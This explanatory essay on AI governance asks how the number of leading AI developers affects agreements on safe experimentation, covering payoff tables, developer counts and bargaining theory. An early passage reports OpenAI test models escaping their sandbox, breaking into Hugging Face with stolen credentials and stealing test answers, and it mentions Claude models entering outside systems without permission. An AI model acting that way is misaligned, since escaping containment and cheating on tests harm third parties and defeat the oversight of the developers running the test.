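# How the number of AI developers affects agreement on safe experimentation, and when to seek one

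## What developers would agree on, and why their number matters

A handful of companies train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. They include OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini), and they compete for customers, researchers and computing power. Experiments on such a system can do harm before anyone outside the company has used it, and most precautions against that harm take time. Each company would find it easier to take these precautions if its rivals did too. People in AI governance, the field that studies how companies and states should control AI, therefore often argue that the leading developers should agree on how to experiment safely, and do so soon, while there are still few of them.

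The argument depends on the claim that a few developers can agree more easily than many. To judge this claim, readers need to know what the developers would agree to and why they don't take the precautions on their own.

### What counts as safe experimentation

Safe experimentation means training, testing and internally using powerful AI systems under agreed precautions, including points at which to slow down or stop. The rules cover work inside each company, so a developer can break them without releasing anything.

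An incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 shows why internal work matters. The company was testing the hacking skills of two models in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to be isolated. The models found an unknown software flaw that let them reach the open internet. Nolan (2026) recounts in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they then used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and steal the test answers. Hugging Face detected the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own experiment.

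A containment rule would set how tightly a developer must isolate a model during a test like this one, and who watches it. A rule on shared incident reports would set how fast the developer must warn the victim, and what it must tell its rivals so that they don't repeat the mistake. OpenAI had already suggested something similar in *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), which urged the leading companies to share what they learn about new risks. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Anthropic has reported four cases of Claude models getting into other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta has disclosed a testing incident of its own.

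Other precautions come before a large training run begins. In August 2026 OpenAI put on hold its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful behaviour). EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate* reports that the company meanwhile continued smaller runs and tests to see how the models behaved and whether the safeguards worked. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants the law to require a risk assessment before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

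Another concern is recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build its own successor. Each generation could speed up work on the next until people can no longer follow what is happening. When a new model advances the state of the art, Anthropic now waits 14 days before using it for research on future models, except for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The wait gives people time to study the new model before it helps build the next one.

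The most ambitious terms would set in advance the capability level at which every developer stops. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that developers commit to common capability limits and cross them only after reaching concrete milestones in understanding and monitoring their models. He did not say what the first limit should be, according to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*. Proposals like this are called pacing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) uses the word to mean slowing capability gains enough for safety work to keep up, without halting development.

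### Why one developer's caution is expensive

Developers can take many of these precautions alone, and sometimes they do. Anthropic put off the main training of its next model from November 2026 to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve its security and its alignment (how reliably the model does what its makers intend). Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, Freedom Bunker reports. If "a few months" means three, a six-week delay uses up nearly half of the lead. OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September and later cited the competitive disadvantage of that pause as a reason for common standards, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

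In a simple model with invented numbers, two developers, A and B, share a market worth 100. Each chooses either to be careful or to race. If both make the same choice, each gets 50. If only one races, it gets 80 and the other gets 20. Racing also makes an accident more likely, and an accident hurts both developers, so each developer that races lowers A's and B's expected payoffs by 20 each.

| | B is careful | B races |
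|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | A gets 50, B gets 50 | A gets 0, B gets 60 |
| **A races** | A gets 60, B gets 0 | A gets 10, B gets 10 |

If B is careful, A gets 60 by racing and 50 by being careful. If B races, A gets 10 by racing and nothing by being careful. A gets 10 more by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 10 each, although both could have had 50. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* applies the term to the AI companies. A developer that races while its rival holds back is free riding, because it benefits from the rival's restraint and exercises none itself. Here, its loss from risk is 20 instead of the 40 it would be if both raced.

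The result depends on A gaining more from racing alone (an extra 30 of the market) than it loses in added risk (20). If A came to believe that its racing added more than 30 in risk to itself, it would hold back with or without an agreement. This may partly explain why accidents change behaviour. According to Axios, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that the Hugging Face break-in was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and that it forced the company to pause training.

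An agreement can also change the payoffs. Suppose a developer that races while the other keeps its word loses 15, through cancelled contracts or a damaged reputation. Racing against a careful rival now brings 45, less than the 50 from being careful. Racing is still the better reply to a racing rival, so A's choice depends on what it expects B to do. With these payoffs, A does better by being careful only if it thinks B is more than two-thirds likely to be careful.

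*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists five factors that make AI companies more likely to cooperate. Four correspond to the cells of the table: a better outcome when both cooperate, a smaller loss for a company that cooperates alone, a smaller gain for one that exploits the other's caution, and a worse outcome when neither cooperates. The fifth is confidence that others will cooperate. In the original table, confidence makes no difference, because racing is the better choice whatever the other company does. Once the penalty is added, confidence determines whether a company cooperates. A promise by itself would therefore probably achieve little, as would a penalty that nobody expects to work.

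In a strict prisoner's dilemma, no company would slow down alone, but both OpenAI and Anthropic have done so. Amodei explains this by what he calls the "race to the top", in which careful companies attract better staff and rivals copy their practices to compete for the same people. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice won them over, and that those companies then take more interest in it. Amodei is an interested party, but the mechanism is plausible and would raise the payoff to caution.

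AI companies have a worse record on larger sacrifices. Nine of the 12 leading companies set thresholds at which their models would require caution, then moved them as competition grew, according to *If AI has a one-in-five chance of destroying us*, an opinion piece in The Business Times. The table probably exaggerates how hard a company finds it to accept a delay of a few weeks. It's a better guide to what would happen if caution meant a year's delay.

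Even a company willing to accept the disadvantages of pausing alone may not achieve much by doing so. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, acknowledges that one company could pause immediately, but that this would mainly change who is in front. A meaningful pause would need several well-resourced developers, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions and verify that the others had stopped.

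### The claim about numbers

The claim is that each additional developer makes norms and agreements harder to reach, so ambitious efforts to reach them should be made while there are still few developers.

OpenAI came close to making this whole argument in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), a short essay by Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever about AI far beyond human ability. They called for coordination among the leading development efforts, and suggested that these might agree to limit how much AI capability grows each year. They also wrote that the number of actors building the technology was "rapidly increasing", but they gave this as one reason superintelligence would be hard to stop and did not use it to argue for a quick agreement.

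*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) says that only a handful of companies are at the leading edge, because the work takes so much computing power, money and expertise, but that this may not last. With few developers to supervise, a regulator spends less on enforcement and can review each one faster and more thoroughly. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) describes the number of actors as large and growing, and concludes that none of them can coordinate development alone. The papers count different things, as the larger count includes universities, nations and open-source communities, most of which could stay outside an agreement without ruining it. The claim depends on the number of key developers, those whose refusal to join would defeat the agreement's purpose because their systems are the most capable or close behind.

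The best-known recent appeal is *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that employees of the leading companies published in July 2026. Its page listed 1,171 names, including Amodei, Pachocki and the chief scientist of Meta's AI division. By 4 August the count had passed 1,300, according to *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (Gottheimer, 2026). The signatories wrote that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", which describes a prisoner's dilemma. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for slowing down, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they want the option of a pause, not a pause itself.

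The statement contains nothing about the number of developers, but it supports preparing early and the premise that a developer who holds back alone puts itself at a disadvantage. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, went a little further in a personal comment beside his signature, where he hoped that companies would start designing the mechanisms voluntarily before the government got involved. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, argued most bluntly for haste, saying that without groundwork it will be too late, and the world will either fail to coordinate or have to do it by much worse means.

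Public calls for a pause go back to 2023, but Amodei thinks they made little sense then, because models were too weak to show the failures that safety researchers needed to study, and so nobody could have used the time well. If he is right, the third part of the claim doesn't follow from the other two. The number of developers may be lowest when they know too little to write useful terms. Waiting would then let them learn more, but more developers would have to agree.

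The number of developers could matter in four ways. First, each additional developer has its own interests, so terms that suit everyone are harder to find. Second, each developer has less incentive to show restraint, because in a larger group its own restraint does less to protect it, while the temptation to free ride remains. Third, a larger group is more likely to include at least one reckless developer. Fourth, somebody has to monitor each additional developer's conduct.

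A small group of developers that can easily agree on safety can also agree on other things, such as keeping out rivals. Freedom Bunker reports that Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that rules aimed only at developers rich enough to afford large legal teams let those developers write the rules and shut out competitors.

### Norms, agreements and laws

The number of developers bears differently on three kinds of restraint that people often run together.

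A norm is a shared expectation about conduct that nobody has signed. For example, leading companies test their models before release, and thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks it would be insane not to. Norms can spread by imitation, so a newcomer can adopt them without negotiating. But they are vague, so a company under pressure can reinterpret them.

An agreement is an explicit set of commitments between named parties, whether or not it is legally binding. One example is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026, signed by President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. It commits developers to internal controls on their models, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor and a supervising committee of the board. Trump called it "morally binding". It has no penalties, and it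 leaves open who picks the auditors and what standards they apply, as NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) points out. Because the accord is so loose, the fact that six companies signed it is weak evidence that six parties could agree on something demanding.

A law binds developers whether or not they consent. California, New York and Illinois have passed transparency laws for developers of advanced AI, and Anthropic backed all three, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. A reluctant developer can lobby against a bill but can't block it just by refusing to take part. The number of developers still affects how much a law costs to enforce, but it matters most for agreements, because each key developer has to accept the agreement and continue to accept it.

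In practice the three overlap. The Accord's text allows for turning its commitments into law later. In The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei says companies should set standards together in the meantime because AI develops faster than legislation. He also says nobody should trust self-regulation as a complete solution.

People who want safer experiments, whether they work at a company, a ministry or a foundation, have limited influence. They can use it now to seek an ambitious agreement among today's leading developers, seek narrower terms that would survive as more members join, focus on law instead, or wait until they know better what to ask for. By the end, the reader should be able to choose among these options for a given number of key developers and rate of new arrivals, and to name the facts that would change that choice.

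## Counting the developers that matter

How many developers have to join an agreement depends on its terms, and for the industry of late 2026 the number can be two or nine. If the leaders agreed to delay one training run by six weeks, a company a year behind them could refuse to join and do little harm, because it would still be far behind when the six weeks were over. If they agreed to a two-year slowdown instead, the same refusal could ruin it.

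A workable procedure has five steps:

1. Write down what the agreement would require and how long it would hold its members back.
2. List every developer whose best system trails the front by less than that time.
3. Cross off those that couldn't keep advancing while the members held back, because they lack chips or learn from the members' models.
4. Treat several developers as one if somebody else can bind them all, and add any outside party whose consent the agreement needs.
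5. Date the count, and repeat it after every major release.

This takes judgement, so regulators and analysts often use figures that are easier to look up instead, such as the computing power behind a model or the number of chips a company uses. Those figures lead to different lists of developers.

### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, the EU's AI Act uses a threshold of 10^25 operations to identify models that pose "systemic risks". Another common threshold is ten times higher, at 10^26.

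The higher line misses some of the best models in the world. On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and many took far fewer (IT之家, *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report). Anthropic might still qualify through one or two exceptions, but a leading developer's membership shouldn't depend on one or two models. Anthropic had earlier told Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its flagship at the time, wasn't a 10^26 model either (quoted in Willison, 2025).

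The threshold is also a poor way to rank developers. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, from Elon Musk's xAI, took 5 × 10^26 operations to train. GPT-5 took about 6.6 × 10^25, and Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, about 5.8 × 10^24. On Epoch's general scale of capability the three score 147, 150 and 148, nearly a tie. Kimi K2.5 came out half a year after Grok 4 and matched it with roughly one eighty-sixth of the compute. Epoch labels the Grok 4 and GPT-5 estimates speculative, but they would have to be wrong by a huge factor for the threshold to rank these developers well.

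Lowering the threshold to 10^25 doesn't fix this. Kimi K2.5 would still fall below it, while a growing number of models that threaten nobody's lead would exceed it. Epoch AI concludes from its forecast of model counts that any rule with a compute threshold must handle a large number of models or raise the threshold over time. Developers also often keep secret how much compute they used, so outsiders have to guess. To find models above 10^25, Epoch AI searched leaderboards for any that scored as well as the weakest model known to exceed the threshold, so even a count by compute ends up relying on a measure of capability.

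### Lead in months

The lag that matters for an agreement is the time a follower would need to match today's best systems. Nobody can observe this directly, so analysts measure how long ago the leaders had a system as good as the follower's current one, and assume the follower will need the same amount of time to match today's best.

The usual measure of AI capabilities is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which Epoch AI combines scores from many tests into one scale. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a gap of seven points corresponds to about six months of progress.

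Even with a good scale, there are several ways to estimate how many months one developer trails another. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had already scored 153.5 five months earlier, so five months is too short an estimate of Moonshot's lag. Eight months is too long, because Kimi K2.6 slightly beat the 150.0 that OpenAI's GPT-5 had scored more than eight months earlier. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, prefers to fit smooth lines through the scores. A rough version of this method divides the 7.8 points between Kimi K2.6 and the best model of that month, GPT-5.5 Pro, by a rate of 14 points a year, which gives a lag of between six and seven months. The scores are also uncertain, and Epoch's range for Kimi K2.6 is 148 to 159.

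By the same arithmetic, Epoch's scores from May 2026 put Google 2.3 months behind OpenAI, Anthropic 2.7, Meta 3.6, Moonshot 6.6, and the Chinese companies Alibaba and Z.ai about eight. A three-month window therefore contains three developers, including OpenAI, a four-month window four, and a nine-month window at least seven. People who disagree about how many developers matter may just be assuming slowdowns of different lengths.

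The answer also depends on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 tests to compare closed models with open-weight ones, which anyone can download. The open models trailed by four to six months on public tests and by eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune their models to tests they have seen, so I expect the private figure to be more accurate.

 

Another index puts Moonshot even closer. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) ranks Moonshot's Kimi K3 third in the world in July 2026. The top three models came from three different companies and were within three points of each other.

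### Share of computing power

Chips limit how many experiments a developer can run, so a company's share of them helps predict its position next year. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five developers were using at the end of 2025, measured in equivalents of the Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip. The estimates are 1.74 million for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1.00 million for Meta and 0.62 million for SpaceX's AI division (the former xAI).

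Five unequal companies may behave more like three or four. The effective number expresses this. Square each developer's share, add up the squares, and divide one by the total:

effective number = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

Five developers with equal shares have an effective number of 5. If their shares are 40, 30, 15, 10 and 5%, the squared shares are 0.16, 0.09, 0.0225, 0.01 and 0.0025, which add up to 0.285. The effective number is then one divided by 0.285, or about 3.5.

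Epoch's five developers have chip shares of roughly 28, 26, 19, 16 and 10%, which gives an effective number of 4.5. Google's figure is the least certain, but even at the top of Epoch's range for it the effective number is 4.1, so no company dominates the other four in chips.

The effective number is useful for following concentration over time but a poor guide to whom to invite, because a tiny developer hardly changes it. Removing the 5% developer from the example only lowers the effective number from 3.5 to 3.2. But if that developer is close behind in capability and intends to race, the agreement needs its signature as much as any other developer's.

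Shares also depend on which developers the analyst includes. In *AI Chip Users* (2026), Epoch AI starts with American developers because it knows them best, but acknowledges that the leading Chinese developers are capable enough to belong on the list. It estimates that the five together probably use less than half of the world's AI computing power. Someone outside the agreement could, in principle, use much of the rest.

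### Ability to spoil an agreement

A developer that refuses to join a slowdown can defeat the agreement's purpose if it reaches today's front before the slowdown ends. If it trails by L months and, while the members hold back, advances at a fraction s of the front's earlier speed, it reaches today's front after L/s months.

A developer that is seven months behind and continues at full speed (s = 1) arrives after seven months, in time to spoil a one-year slowdown but not a six-month one. At half speed, it arrives after 14 months, too late to spoil either.

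Followers could plausibly slow to half speed. Some rely on distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, and they would have less to learn from if the leaders stopped improving. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, considers distillation a key reason Chinese models stay close to the leaders, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. Nobody knows how much speed the followers would lose, so the count of developers that matter for a long slowdown has to be a range.

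Amodei reasons the same way. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian quotes his view that the American lead over China limits how far democracies can slow down. She asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. Without one, step 1 of the procedure can't be completed, so the count can't be finished.

For containment rules, however, a developer counts if its systems can cause harm, and its distance from the leader hardly matters. A developer with a dangerous model and an insecure sandbox can do damage without overtaking anybody.

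The table applies the criteria to late 2026. By November, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were the top two models on the ECI, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. The entries marked "probably" and "perhaps" are judgements based on scores from earlier in the year.

| Developer | Model above 10^26 operations | Top two on the ECI | Within six months of the front | At least 10% of the five's chips | Could spoil a one-year slowdown |
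|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Unclear | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Unclear | No | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| SpaceX's AI division | Yes | No | Probably | Barely | Yes |
| Moonshot | Apparently not | No | Perhaps | Not covered | Probably |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek, Z.ai | Apparently not | No | Probably not | Not covered | Perhaps |
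| Newer companies, such as Thinking Machines | Unclear | No | Probably not | Not covered | Probably not |
| **Count** | **At least 1, perhaps more than 5** | **2** | **3 to 6** | **5** | **5 to 9** |

According to published estimates, SpaceX's AI division is the only developer certain to pass the compute threshold, and it isn't in the top two. An agreement that chose its members by this threshold could therefore start with the wrong company.

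### Veto players

A veto player is any party whose consent an agreement needs, whether or not it trains models. Governments, chip makers and cloud companies can all be veto players, and they can make the number of parties that must agree larger or smaller than the number of developers.

Suppose the five American developers want an agreement under which cloud companies report large training runs, Nvidia builds a monitoring feature into its chips, and the US government promises not to prosecute the developers for colluding. The government, Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle would also have to agree, which raises the number of parties from five to ten.

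Cloud companies matter here because they own most of the hardware. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. It says OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. Some suppliers are also rivals. For example, SpaceX's AI division owns Colossus 1, a large data centre in Tennessee, and Epoch AI lists Anthropic as the user.

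A supplier has a veto only when an agreement requires its help, for example to report on customers or to refuse chips to an outsider. Anthropic can train less without asking Amazon, though it may still have to pay for computing it doesn't use. Its draft share prospectus lists at least $518 billion in computing commitments over about ten years, and it owes about 80% of that whether or not it uses the capacity, Inc. Russia reports, citing Reuters. Such terms leave the supplier fairly safe in a slowdown, at the developer's expense.

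Governments can reduce the number of parties that have to agree. If the US government could impose the same terms on all five American developers, their separate consent would no longer matter and they would count as one party. Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, describes Donald Trump and Xi Jinping as the two key holders, which would reduce the number of parties worldwide to two.

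Some evidence suggests that Washington has this power. According to Zvi's *AI #173*, the White House used export controls in June 2026 to shut down two of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. But customers were already using those models. Stopping an experiment inside a company is harder, since the government first has to know about it. And having only one party that matters helps only if that party wants an agreement.

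### Is the field growing?

The case for acting early assumes that the number of key developers is rising. The most striking support for this comes from Artificial Analysis's index, on which six companies had a model scoring above 50 in mid-July 2026, up from two in early June.

That was a real change, but 50 is a fixed score. Everyone's models improve, so the number of developers above any fixed score rises even when the leaders are pulling away. Fixed compute thresholds have the same flaw. To see whether more developers are near the frontier, one has to count those no more than a fixed time behind the leader.

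The number of developers at the very front has stayed at two or three, though not always the same ones. Epoch AI finds that every model that has led the ECI since 2023 came from the United States. OpenAI and Google traded the record in early 2025, and Anthropic and OpenAI held the top two places in November 2026.

The number of developers close to the leaders can change within months. In May 2026, Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) argued that only five companies had been able to pay for a cutting-edge model, that two of them led, and that there was no obvious reason to expect such a model from Meta. In August, Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026) reported that Meta and SpaceX had closed much of the gap, with SpaceX's Grok 4.6 about level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A membership list fixed in May would have left out two companies that looked necessary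 to an agreement by August.

Growth is clearest among the followers, many of them Chinese. According to Caixin Global (2026), the *AI Index*, Stanford University's annual survey, put the best American and Chinese models only 2.7% apart and counted 50 notable American models and 30 Chinese ones. The survey itself, *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), calls the leading models "nearly indistinguishable from one another". By Epoch's figures, however, Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average since 2023, and never by less than four. Both findings can be true because the percentage gap shrinks as models approach the maximum score on a test, even if the follower remains as many months behind. The *AI Index* warns that many tests have reached that point, so the gap in months is more useful for an agreement.

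Open-weight models aren't clearly catching up either. Epoch AI put their average lag at three months in October 2025 and four months for January to May 2026. In hacking ability, which matters more for containment, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months. The UK's AI Security Institute found a lag of four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

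Even with a steady lag, once a capability appears in an open-weight model, anyone with enough chips can experiment with it, and no agreement among developers can withdraw it. If a kind of experiment becomes dangerous at some level of capability, a handful of companies can control it for perhaps four to ten months. After that, thousands of experimenters could run it.

Computing power is the main reason to doubt that a Chinese developer will soon join the leaders. The United States has about 16 times as much of it for training as China, although Chinese models are only about six and a half months behind, according to ServerNews's report on the Institute for Progress study. One of China's largest AI data centres, Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, has the equivalent of 81,000 H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). That is 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus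 2, the world's largest AI data centre, and about an eighth of what SpaceX's AI division was using at the end of 2025. Epoch expects Horinger to reach the equivalent of 141,000 H100s in early 2028.

Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* explains that China is short of chips, not electricity. The shortage looks likely to last. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of advanced memory in 2028, its output would be about 11% of Nvidia's. Chinese developers can get around the shortage by renting chips abroad. The Institute for Progress expects China's access to foreign cloud computing to grow from the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026 to 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

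Meanwhile, Epoch finds that spending on computing power is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. If capability follows spending, the number of leading developers will stay small even as the number behind them grows.

Entries and exits since 2023 fit this picture. Musk founded xAI in 2023. It reached the leading group within about two years, and SpaceX absorbed it in 2026. Meta fell out of the leading group and later returned. Google merged its two AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, in 2023. Inflection, whose Inflection-2 was among the first models trained with more than 10^25 operations, effectively stopped competing in 2024, when Microsoft hired its founders and most of its staff. Thinking Machines joined the followers in July 2026 with an open-weight model called Inkling, which Tunguz (2026) lists among a flurry of open releases that also included Kimi K3.

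At the end of 2023, three or four developers were within six months of the frontier: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and perhaps Inflection. In late 2026 there are five or six, a net gain of about one every year and a half. At that rate, waiting a year to negotiate a short delay would probably add one party at most. The same wait is riskier for a long slowdown, because the developers seven or eight months behind would also need to join, and their number has grown faster.

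## Estimating how bargaining and monitoring costs grow

A one-year slowdown would need between five and nine developers. Nine could find it slightly harder to agree than five, or several times harder, depending on what makes agreement difficult. The table gives rough estimates of the number of links members need to monitor each other, the chance that everyone consents, and the chance that someone runs a dangerous experiment by mistake.

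| Parties | Links if every pair deals directly | Links through a central body | Chance that all consent, at 90% each | Chance that at least one wrongly goes ahead, at 5% each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 4 | 66% | 19% |
| 5 | 10 | 5 | 59% | 23% |
| 9 | 36 | 9 | 39% | 37% |
| 16 | 120 | 16 | 19% | 56% |
| 20 | 190 | 20 | 12% | 64% |

### Links between members

If every developer deals directly with every other, n developers need n(n − 1)/2 links. Each developer has n − 1 partners, and dividing by two avoids counting each link twice. A link could be a secure channel for incident reports or an arrangement to inspect each other's test environments. Going from 4 developers to 16 raises the number of links from 6 to 120, a 20-fold increase.

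With a central body, each developer needs only one link, to that body. Oil companies pumping from the same underground reservoir at the Yates field in Texas did something similar in the 1920s, hiring an umpire to check that everyone kept to the output limits and to settle disputes (Libecap and Wiggins, 1984, *Contractual Responses to the Common Pool*). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are reportedly working on an industry standards body (Business Today, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks*), which could do a similar job.

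This arithmetic assumes that all links cost the same. A link to a central body probably costs more than one between two developers, because the body needs staff and security, and every member has to trust it with secrets. If it costs three times as much, the central body is cheaper only when there are more than seven members. Somebody also has to pay for the body, and in the East Texas field, which had far more companies than Yates, only the large companies paid their share of the umpire's costs.

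For the number of developers relevant to AI, the added links are a fairly weak reason to worry about one more developer. A fifth member adds four links, or one if there is a central body, and companies that spend billions on computing can afford the extra expense.

### Getting everyone to consent

If each developer has a 90% chance of accepting the terms, and no developer's decision depends on another's, the chance that all n accept is 0.9^n. This also assumes that the terms are fixed, but in practice negotiators rewrite terms that are about to fail.

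*Group size and decision rules in legislative bargaining* (Miller and Vanberg, 2014) reports an experiment with 101 Oxford students in which groups of three split £20 and groups of seven split £50. Each group voted on one member's proposal, and if it failed, the pot shrank by half. When everyone had to agree, 74% of first proposals passed in groups of three and 67% in groups of seven.

In the small groups, members accepted other people's proposals 84% of the time. If members of the larger groups had accepted at the same rate and voted independently, only 35% of their proposals would have passed. But they accepted 91% of the time, which raises the prediction to 57%. The actual pass rate was 67%, probably because votes weren't independent, since members tend to like the same even splits and dislike the same greedy ones.

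The number of people therefore mattered much less than the simple calculation implies. Developers might not do as well as the students, though. The students were dividing money, which has an obvious fair split, but nobody knows what a fair slowdown would be for one company with a lead and another with more chips. The students also lost half the pot whenever they failed to agree, which gave them a strong reason to settle.

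### Hold-outs and private information

When everyone must consent, each party can demand a large concession in return for signing. Suppose an agreement is worth 100 in total and each developer insists on a gain of 30. Three developers can all get that much, but four would need 120. In AI, the concession might be a later start date, or an exemption for a training run that a company has already planned.

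The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock analysed this problem in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), in a chapter available on Econlib as *The Costs of Decision-Making*. In a two-party negotiation, a party that refuses to compromise knows it may wreck the deal and lose its own gain. With more parties, each feels less responsible for the outcome and less certain that conceding will secure a deal. Buchanan and Tullock therefore expected bargaining costs to rise with group size, probably at an increasing rate.

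Laboratory evidence for this stubbornness is mixed. Miller and Vanberg's *Decision costs in legislative bargaining*, an earlier experiment with groups of three, found that people rejected offers more often when the vote had to be unanimous. In the later experiment, after accounting for what people were offered, neither group size nor unanimity made them tougher overall.

Parties can also hide what an agreement is worth to them. Suppose a group of developers is considering a shared testing centre that costs 25 per member. Each privately values it at 20 or 40, with equal probability. They build it if the values they claim add up to at least the total cost. Anyone who claims 20 pays 20, and those who claim 40 split the rest of the cost.

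With two developers, one that values the centre at 40 should say so if it expects the other to be honest. It gains an average of 12.5 by telling the truth but only 10 by claiming 20, because the lie stops the project half the time. With four developers, the lie stops the project only one time in eight, so a developer that expects the others to be honest gains an average of 17.5 by lying and about 10.6 by telling the truth. But if all four always claim 20, their claims total 80, which is less than the centre's cost of 100, so nobody builds it. It would have been worth building 15 times out of 16.

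Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, proved that the chance of a group approving a worthwhile project falls towards zero as the group grows, if everyone must agree and each party's valuation is private and independent of the others'. The theorem describes what happens as the group becomes very large, so an organiser can't use it to estimate how much less likely agreement is among six developers than among four.

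Simpler terms can avoid part of the problem. The oil companies could have saved the most by handing a whole field to one operator and sharing the profits, but first they would have had to agree on what each company's land was worth. Estimates were expensive and often badly wrong. By 1947 only 12 of some 3,000 American fields were fully under one operator. Libecap and Wiggins found that companies turned instead to output quotas, which didn't require a final valuation. Similarly, a waiting period of the same length for everyone avoids the estimates of lost revenue that developers would need if a slowdown compensated each of them.

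### The unilateralist's curse

One party can block a good agreement, and without an agreement, one party can also run a bad experiment. If each of n developers has an independent chance p of wrongly judging a dangerous experiment to be safe, the chance that at least one runs it is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 5%, that chance is 23% for five developers and 64% for twenty.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. It resembles an auction, where the winner often overpays. Armstrong (2016) points out in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that all the other bidders think the winner paid too much. Similarly, the developer that runs a disputed experiment is likely to be the one that most underestimates its danger.

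The unilateralist's curse arises only when any one party can act without the others and the result is equally good or bad whoever acts. The parties must also share the goal of doing good and differ only in their estimates, with independent errors. Nobody has to be selfish or biased. In an example from Bostrom and colleagues, a project's harm equals the typical error in judging its value. Each agent then has about a 16% chance of mistaking the project for a beneficial one, and with four agents the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50%.

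AI companies don't fully meet the condition about goals, since each also profits from going ahead. The 5% covers only honest misjudgement, so commercial pressure would add to it. The chance for each developer matters about as much as the number of developers. With five developers at 10% each, there is a 41% chance that at least one goes ahead, and with ten at 5% each, the chance is 40%. An organiser who can't stop new developers from arriving could therefore do nearly as much good by helping the existing ones judge their experiments better.

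Bostrom and colleagues propose three remedies:

- **Share evidence and reasoning before deciding.** This can fail if the evidence is itself dangerous to share, or if people still disagree after seeing it.
- **Demand stronger evidence before acting alone.** In one version of their model, an agent should act only if the project looks better than harmless by 0.54 of a typical error when there are two agents, and by a full typical error when there are four.
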